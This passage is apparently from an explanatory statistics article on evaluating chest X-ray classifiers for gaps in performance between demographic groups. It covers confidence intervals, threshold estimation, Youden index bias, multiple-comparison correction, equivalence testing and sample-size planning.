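| | Obstructed examinations | Sensitivity | Interval if examinations were independent | Interval from drawing patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,618 | 0.70 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.74 |
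| Black patients | 51 | 0.82 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.52–1.00 |

The fourth column is calculated from the counts. For Black patients, the interval more than doubles in width, so the 51 examinations are worth about as much as ten independent ones. (The hospital had no records of ethnicity, so Nashnoush and colleagues inferred it from surnames.)

They also picked one examination per patient at random, 100 times, and report a sensitivity of 0.69 with an interval of 0.66 to 0.72. This interval is too narrow because it reflects only which examination they picked from each of the same 708 patients. About 315 of those patients would count as obstructed in each draw, which gives an ordinary margin of error of about 5 points, not 3.

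### When the threshold is also an estimate

So far, the threshold has been a known number. If a study sets a group's threshold to reach a target FPR, it has to estimate that threshold from the group's healthy patients, and the error carries over to the sensitivity. The variance is then approximately

TPR × (1 − TPR) / n₁ + s² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / n₀,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of sick and healthy patients and s is the slope of the ROC curve at the target. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* derives this formula for software that searches for drug molecules, with active molecules in place of the sick and inactive ones in place of the healthy.

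The first term is familiar. The second arises because the true FPR at an estimated threshold can differ from the target by a few points, and the slope converts that error into an error in TPR. With a slope of 4, an FPR 3 points too high makes the TPR about 12 points too high.

The next table shows the 95% margins for 100 sick patients from group A, the invented group whose scores are normally distributed.

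| Target FPR | ROC slope | Threshold known | Estimated from 1,000 healthy patients | Estimated from 100 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 8 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| 5% | 3.9 | 10 points | 11 points | 19 points |

A strict target therefore needs many more healthy patients, because the curve is steep there.

A shared threshold makes the second term small if the whole population includes many healthy patients. For effusion in CheXpert, 22,730 scans determine the threshold, and its error adds only about half a point of uncertainty. That error also moves every group's sensitivity in the same direction, so most of it cancels in the gap between groups. The term disappears if researchers fix the threshold beforehand on validation data and measure only how the classifier performs at that threshold.

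The paper on *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, warns that confidence intervals at a fixed threshold and at a fixed specificity "answer different questions". In its example, which uses a clinical score for bleeding around the brain, the interval for sensitivity is 26 to 54% at a fixed threshold and 33 to 69% at a specificity of 90%. The second interval is wider, partly because the two are at different points on the curve.

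The slope also has to be estimated, most simply by measuring how much the TPR rises between an FPR slightly below the target and one slightly above it. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) recommends a version of this method that uses only the ranks of the scores, with a window that narrows as the sample grows. In a small group, the window has to either be wide or contain few patients, so the estimated margin is uncertain too.

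### The variance of J, and why its maximum is too high

At a set threshold, the TPR and the FPR come from different patients, so their errors are independent, as *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) notes for random samples. The variance of J is therefore the sum of the two variances:

TPR × (1 − TPR) / n₁ + FPR × (1 − FPR) / n₀.

The errors are not fully independent if a patient has some scans with the condition and some without. The formula for J's variance is the previous formula with a slope of 1, so J near its maximum is about as uncertain as the sensitivity at a fixed FPR.

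For pneumothorax, J was 0.60 in Black patients and 0.55 in White patients. Given the number of scans in the original test set, the margin of error on this 0.05 difference is about 0.07, without accounting for repeated scans. The apparently better separation of Black patients with and without pneumothorax could easily be due to chance.

*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index* defines the index as the highest J across all thresholds, and the formula does not apply to that maximum. Chance makes the measured J too high at some thresholds and too low at others. The maximum tends to come from a threshold where J is too high, so it overestimates the true index on average.

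The bias is easiest to see with useless scores, whose true J is 0 at every threshold. This is the average maximum J that they produce:

| Sick and healthy patients | Average maximum J |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.23 |
| 25 and 25 | 0.16 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.03 |

The upward bias in maximum J is smaller for a good classifier, because only thresholds near the best one have a realistic chance of producing the maximum. But it is still larger in small groups, so comparing each group's maximum J overstates performance most in the smallest group and can hide a real disadvantage there. Choosing the threshold on one set of patients and measuring J on another removes the bias.

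### Intervals from a resampled test set

Glocker and colleagues report much narrower intervals for the pneumothorax result. Their 95% intervals for J are 0.58 to 0.62 for Black patients and 0.53 to 0.56 for White patients. They calculated these from a test set they had resampled to match the groups, which contains many copies of the same Black patients' scans. The gap is therefore less secure than the lack of overlap suggests.

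Resampling makes the TPR interval for "No finding" on CheXpert much narrower. The original test set has 312 scans of Black patients with this label, and Glocker and colleagues report a TPR of 0.84 with an interval of 0.80 to 0.88. On the resampled set, the TPR is 0.81 and the interval is 0.80 to 0.82. An interval that narrow would normally require several thousand different scans, but the resampled set has no new patients.

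Matching should generally widen the interval because it gives extra weight to the Black patients who are most like the other groups in age, so the estimate depends more heavily on fewer people. For each bootstrap sample, a sounder method would draw patients from the original test set, build a new matched set from them, reset the threshold and recalculate the rates.

The intervals on the original test set are probably too narrow as well. Glocker and colleagues used 2,000 bootstrap samples "stratified by targets", which keeps the numbers of scans with and without the condition constant, but they do not mention keeping each patient's scans together. Their results match the formula for independent scans, which gives exactly the published intervals of 0.80 to 0.88 for 312 scans and a TPR of 0.84, and 0.68 to 0.74 for Black patients' 897 effusion scans and a TPR of 0.71. In the foundation-model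 study, they checked that their conclusions about the networks' features held with one scan per patient, but they did not repeat this check for the error rates.

The 6-point gap in sensitivity for effusion on CheXpert is probably too large to be explained by sampling error alone. Its margin of error is about 3 points if scans are independent and a little over 4 if repeated scans double the variance. There is weaker evidence that the network is worse at distinguishing Black patients with an effusion from those without one. On the original test set, the AUC was 0.86 for both Black and White patients, with an interval of 0.85 to 0.88 for Black patients. The 2-point gap appeared only after resampling. If the resampled estimate is no more precise than the original, the margin of error is about as large as the gap.

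### Fifty-four comparisons

Nashnoush and colleagues compared men with women, five age groups with patients aged 65 to 74, and three ethnic groups with White patients. They tested each of these nine pairs on six measures, for a total of 54 comparisons. If no real differences existed, testing at the 5% significance level would still produce two or three false findings on average.

They therefore applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a set of k tests by k, the next smallest by k − 1, and so on. This limits the chance of any false finding in the set to 5%. After correction, 13 of the 54 comparisons were significant. For example, the network found 43% of obstructed examinations in Asian patients and 75% in White patients, and it found 30% in patients under 45 and 76% in those aged 65 to 74.

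The correction was applied separately to each measure within sex, age and ethnicity, so it was milder than a correction across all 54 tests. Men versus women was the only comparison within sex, so its p-values did not change. Some of the 13 findings would not survive a correction across all 54 tests, such as the difference in negative predictive value between Hispanic and White patients, which had a corrected p-value of 0.048. The 13 findings are also not independent, because some measures overlap. Likelihood ratios, for instance, are calculated from sensitivity and specificity.

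Asian patients also had a lower FPR (19% compared with 33%), so a shift in scores explains part of the gap in sensitivity. Under the normal model, roughly 16 points of the 32-point gap would remain at a common FPR of 20%, but this estimate is very uncertain because the group had only 191 obstructed examinations.

Comparing every pair of the 96 combinations of race, sex, age and insurance from the earlier section would take 4,560 tests. *meval* instead tests each group once against an opposite group, such as women under 25 against men aged 25 or over. That leaves 96 tests, but a significant result does not show whether the difference is due to sex or age.

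### No significant gap is not the same as no gap

The network found 74% of obstructed examinations in men and 65% in women. The difference was not significant (p = 0.052), but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 17 points, so the result does not show that the network works equally well for both sexes. With only 1,000 bootstrap samples, another run could easily have produced a p-value below 0.05.

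To show that two groups are equal for practical purposes, researchers first choose the largest gap they would consider unimportant. Nashnoush and colleagues chose 0.05 and called a pair equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay between −0.05 and +0.05. An interval can then lead to four different conclusions:

| Interval for the gap, in points | Significant? | Equivalent within 5 points? | Conclusion |
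|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to +2 | No | Yes | Any gap is small |
| −4 to +10 | No | No | Too few patients to tell |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Yes | A real but small gap |
| +7 to +15 | Yes | No | A real gap of more than 5 points |

None of the 54 comparisons met the standard for equivalence, but Nashnoush and colleagues point out that the test set was too small for this to be evidence of widespread disparities. Even if men and women had had the same measured sensitivity, the interval would have been about 8 points either way. A margin of 0.05 was practically impossible to meet for the positive likelihood ratio, which was around 2 in most groups.

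The same caution applies to the earlier finding in *meval* that racial groups in MIMIC-CXR differed in their error rates for "No finding" but not significantly in AUC. The test set had about 35 "No finding" scans per racial group, all from different patients. With so few scans, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 8 points in each group. Specificity is estimated from roughly 300 scans per group, so a difference in specificity is much easier to detect.

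### How many sick patients a 5-point gap requires

Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, recommends choosing the width of the confidence interval first and calculating the sample size from it. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 246 patients with the condition. If 5% of the people tested have the condition, the study needs to test about 4,900 people. But if two groups each have a margin of 5 points, the margin for the difference between their sensitivities is about 7 points.

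To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, the number of sick patients needed in each of two equally large groups is

n₁ = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁) + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂)] / (TPR₁ − TPR₂)².

Detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.75 at a known threshold takes about 1,090 sick patients per group. If one group is so large that its sensitivity is almost exactly known, the smaller group needs about 590. Setting a separate threshold for each group raises the requirement to about 1,190 per group if there are ten times as many healthy patients as sick ones, and to about 2,100 if there are equal numbers of each. Showing that two groups that both have a sensitivity of 0.80 are equivalent within 5 percentage points takes about 1,350 sick patients per group.

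The table applies the formula to Black and White patients in the CheXpert test set, assuming a sensitivity of 0.80 for White patients. The last two columns give the smallest gap that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| | Black patients' scans with the label | If scans are independent | If repeated scans double the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 146 | 11 points | 16 points |
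| No finding | 312 | 7 points | 11 points |
| Cardiomegaly | 563 | 5 points | 8 points |
| Pleural effusion | 897 | 4 points | 6 points |

Researchers can use cross-validation to evaluate more patients from the same dataset. They train several networks, leaving out a different group of patients each time, and score each patient with the network that did not train on them. For pneumothorax, this would raise the number of Black patients' scans available for evaluation from 146 to 571.
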